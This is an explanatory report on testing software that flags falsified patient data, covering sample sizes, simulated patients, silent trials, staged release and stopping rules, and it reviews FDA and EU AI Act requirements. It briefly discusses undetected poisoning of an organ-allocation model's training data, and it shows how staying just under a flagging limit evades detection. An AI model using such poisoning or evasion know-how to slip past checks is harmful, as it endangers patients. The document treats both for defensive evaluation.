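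Comparing groups takes more cases. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of honest patients in general and 15% of those who use an interpreter. A test needs about 140 honest cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the rate for interpreter users is 10%, the test needs about 430 in each group.

### Where the truth comes from

Testers can score a case only if they know whether its data is true. In real use they often don't know, because few people admit to falsifying data, so testers have to combine several imperfect sources of evidence.

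Human actors can improvise, change the subject and take offence at a question. Schmidgall and colleagues chose psychiatrists partly because they could judge, turn by turn, whether the model had done enough for them to reveal a sensitive fact. But actors have nothing to gain or lose, and trained clinicians may lie more like textbook cases than patients do. Researchers who study feigned illness call one version of this problem the simulation-malingering paradox. They study volunteers who are following instructions to fake, in order to learn about people who fake when they are asked to comply. Actors are also expensive, and even if the model has no failures in 60 scenarios, the result only supports a failure rate below 5%.

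Simulated patients make it practical to run thousands of test conversations. Luo and colleagues used a second language model to check 100 of their dialogues. According to that model, the simulated patients fully showed their assigned behaviours 94.3% of the time and never showed behaviours the script hadn't assigned. The sample included only about six dialogues for each of the 17 versions. The check also tested only whether the simulated patients followed their scripts, so it doesn't show that they behave like real people.

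Evidence on how closely simulated patients resemble real ones is less encouraging. Luo and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2025), in which language models reached 94.9% accuracy on medical scenarios by themselves but only 34.5% when members of the public consulted them about the same kind of scenario. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated users didn't predict these failures. In the psychiatric study, simulated and human patients did agree that the trained model was better, but Schmidgall and colleagues found that the two evaluations diverged in places. Simulated patients may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of the software, but estimating how often it will fail requires real people.

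Testers should also avoid using one model family for the software, the simulated patient and the judge, because related models may share blind spots. Luo and colleagues used older models for the patient and the judge than for the doctors. Schmidgall and colleagues repeated their scoring with another company's model and found the same advantage.

Planted data suits the transplant and monitoring cases. A tester copies genuine records, changes some values and runs the software on the copy, which must never reach the live allocation system. The tester knows exactly which values are false, but the test covers only the kinds of falsification the tester thought of. If human reviewers take part, the proportion of falsified records can also affect how many they catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of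 targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers who perform well in a test full of falsified records may therefore miss a much larger share of them in ordinary work, if such records are rare there.

Later audits use real cases and can help estimate the base rate if they sample records at random, rather than checking only suspicious ones. But auditors may be comparing a false entry with paperwork from the department that falsified it, and their findings can come too late for the patients affected. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimates that manipulation of an organ allocation system's training data could go undetected for three to five years, partly because patient numbers are small and outcomes are slow to appear. The scenario is hypothetical and Abtahi gives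 it a low confidence rating, but small numbers and slow outcomes would also hamper an audit of false laboratory entries.

Confirmed fraud cases have the firmest evidence behind them, but they are also the least representative. They include only people who were caught, and prosecutors can prove a large or clumsy scheme more easily than a single changed figure. Testers therefore can't assume that everyone else was honest. If investigators found the fraud with an earlier version of the same software, these cases will also make the new version look better than it is.

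### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the software processes live data and records what it would have done, but clinicians don't see the result and care continues as usual. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how one exposed a failing model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. The model's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.50 is guessing, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The team found that the infants' ages, the affected side and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model's AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of patients.

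The flag rate is the first figure to examine in a system that looks for false data. The expected rate for the renewal service is 650 flags in 10,000 requests. If there are 2,000, either the honest patients are more varied than the test cases or a data feed is faulty. Staff can investigate a random sample of the flags and work out how many reviewers the service would need. These figures also provide a baseline for later, because nobody outside the project has had a reason to adapt to the rule.

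Silent running can't show how a clinician would respond to a flag or how a patient would feel about one. It also leaves out any check that involves contacting someone. The operator needs one exception to the silence. If the software finds signs that somebody is poisoning a child, a named clinician must see those signs the same day.

### Releasing the software in stages

In the first stage of live use, a clinician can read every flag before it has any effect. Once the error rates are acceptable, the software can request laboratory files and pharmacy logs by itself. In a third stage, it could offer a safe default such as the three-day supply. A clinician should still make any decision to refuse a patient because of suspected falsification.

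The operator should base the number of cases in each stage on the error rate it wants to rule out. If no honest patient in a first stage of 250 is falsely accused, the true rate of false accusations could still be 1.2%. Utah's pilot sets its first threshold at 250, but uses it to measure agreement between doctors and the AI.

A controlled trial can then show whether patients are better off. Researchers should randomise whole clinics, because a doctor who has seen the software's flags for some patients may start to question other patients in the same way. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the software and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. Without such a comparison, an increase in reported falsification could reflect better detection or more suspicion. The evaluation of child-abuse alerts in Wisconsin also had this problem.

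Randomising clinics reduces the effective sample, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. With 20 clinics of 500 patients and a similarity of 0.01, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,670 independent patients, by the earlier formula. The outcomes should include untreated pain, surplus opioids, delays and the number of patients who stop asking for their medicine. Researchers should measure the same outcomes at the clinics without the software, because staff there also disbelieve some honest people.

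### Following up the cases that weren't flagged

An operator that investigates only flagged cases can calculate the positive predictive value but can't tell how many falsified cases the software missed. In the renewal example, the service flags 650 requests and finds that 160 are falsified. Suppose it also investigates a random 500 of the 9,350 unflagged requests and finds two falsified ones. At that rate, the software missed about 37 requests in total, but because the estimate rests on only two cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 134. The check's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 97%.

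A larger random sample would narrow the range, and the service can manage one if it starts with quick checks, such as comparing the patient's answers with the pharmacy log. Investigators shouldn't know which requests the software flagged, or they may look harder at those and find more wrong with them.

### Retesting once people know the rule

A good result in the first month may not last, because people who gain from false data will learn what gets flagged. The Barcelona limit, for example, flags a rise in creatinine of more than 40% since the last result. A hospital that knows the limit can report 0.9, 1.25, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.9 in successive results, more than tripling the figure without any single rise exceeding 40%.

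Before release, the operator can give the full rule to a team of testers and pay them for every false input that gets through. After release, it can look for values that cluster just inside a limit and compare their frequency with the baseline from the silent trial. If 3% of creatinine rises used to fall between 35% and 40%, and 9% do now, hospitals may be adapting their entries to the rule. The increase could also come from more frequent testing, which makes the rise between tests smaller, so the operator should then compare a sample of entries with the laboratories' own files.

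The operator should repeat the matched test after every change to the model, its instructions or its data sources, and at fixed intervals in between. Some of the cases should stay secret from the developer, because if the software is tuned on all of them, a high score may show only that it has learned the answers.

### When to stop

The operator should write down its stopping conditions before launch, when it has no results to defend. It could decide to stop if any patient is seriously harmed because the software delayed or refused treatment over a flag that proved wrong. It could also set a limit on false accusations. If the target rate is at most 1%, the operator might stop after three false accusations among the first 50 honest patients in a random sample. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only about 1.4% of the time.

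Other triggers can be simpler, such as a review queue that exceeds the same-day limit or a wrong-flag rate twice as high in one group as in another. In small groups, a doubled rate should first prompt an investigation, because chance can double a rate based on a few cases. A sudden fall in requests is also worth checking, since honest patients may have stopped asking.

The stopping condition has to specify what happens once the system stops. For the renewal service, doctors could handle every request as they did before launch. If the software instead refused every request while engineers looked for the fault, it would harm the patients the stopping condition is supposed to protect. The person who can stop the system shouldn't earn anything from keeping it running.

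### What US guidance asks for

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support recommends describing how an algorithm was validated, including any groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends stating data quality requirements and explaining how to obtain each input. Software that advises patients or carers, rather than health professionals, counts as a device. The agency warns that clinicians are more likely to rely too much on software when a decision is urgent.

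The recommendations don't mention inputs that someone has made to look normal, and they don't ask developers to measure false accusations.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, comes closer to the subject. It recommends that devices verify the source of information, confirm that nobody changed it in transit, reject values outside safe limits and store security logs off the device. It singles out readings that could harm a patient if faked, such as those a glucose monitor sends to an automatic insulin pump. It also warns that cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity".

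If the monitoring vendor holds the keys, its made-up pulse of 60 would pass all of these checks. Elsewhere, the FDA writes that authenticity implies accurate data, which is true only if the trusted source is honest. The guidance also applies only to devices, and a program that calculates transplant scores from finished laboratory results might not be one.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including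 with inputs designed to make a model err.

This division resembles one in machine learning research. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. A false creatinine value fits neither paragraph neatly. The coordinator who enters it has a login, so is authorised at least to use the system. The software also makes no technical error, because it calculates the correct score for a creatinine of 2.9. A lawyer could argue that the entry is an "inconsistency" under paragraph 4 if it conflicts with the laboratory's file, but that would be harder to argue for a false value that conflicts with nothing. Article 15 doesn't require developers to declare a false accusation rate, and a single accuracy figure could hide a high one.

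These requirements don't yet apply to medical software. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that sets the start date at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the standards, guidance and assessment bodies weren't ready for the earlier dates of August 2027 and August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

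The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical device law and move medical devices to another part of the Act's product list. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The July amendment didn't make that move, so the 2028 date stands unless the proposal becomes law.

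Abtahi writes that regulators and clinical validators rarely require tests of robustness to poisoned training data. Tests of robustness to false data about a single patient are required at least as rarely. A hospital that wants a matched-version test or a false accusation rate will have to require it in the purchase contract. The EU's one opportunity to ask for such figures itself is the guidance and template for post-release monitoring plans, which developers of high-risk systems will need. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish both.
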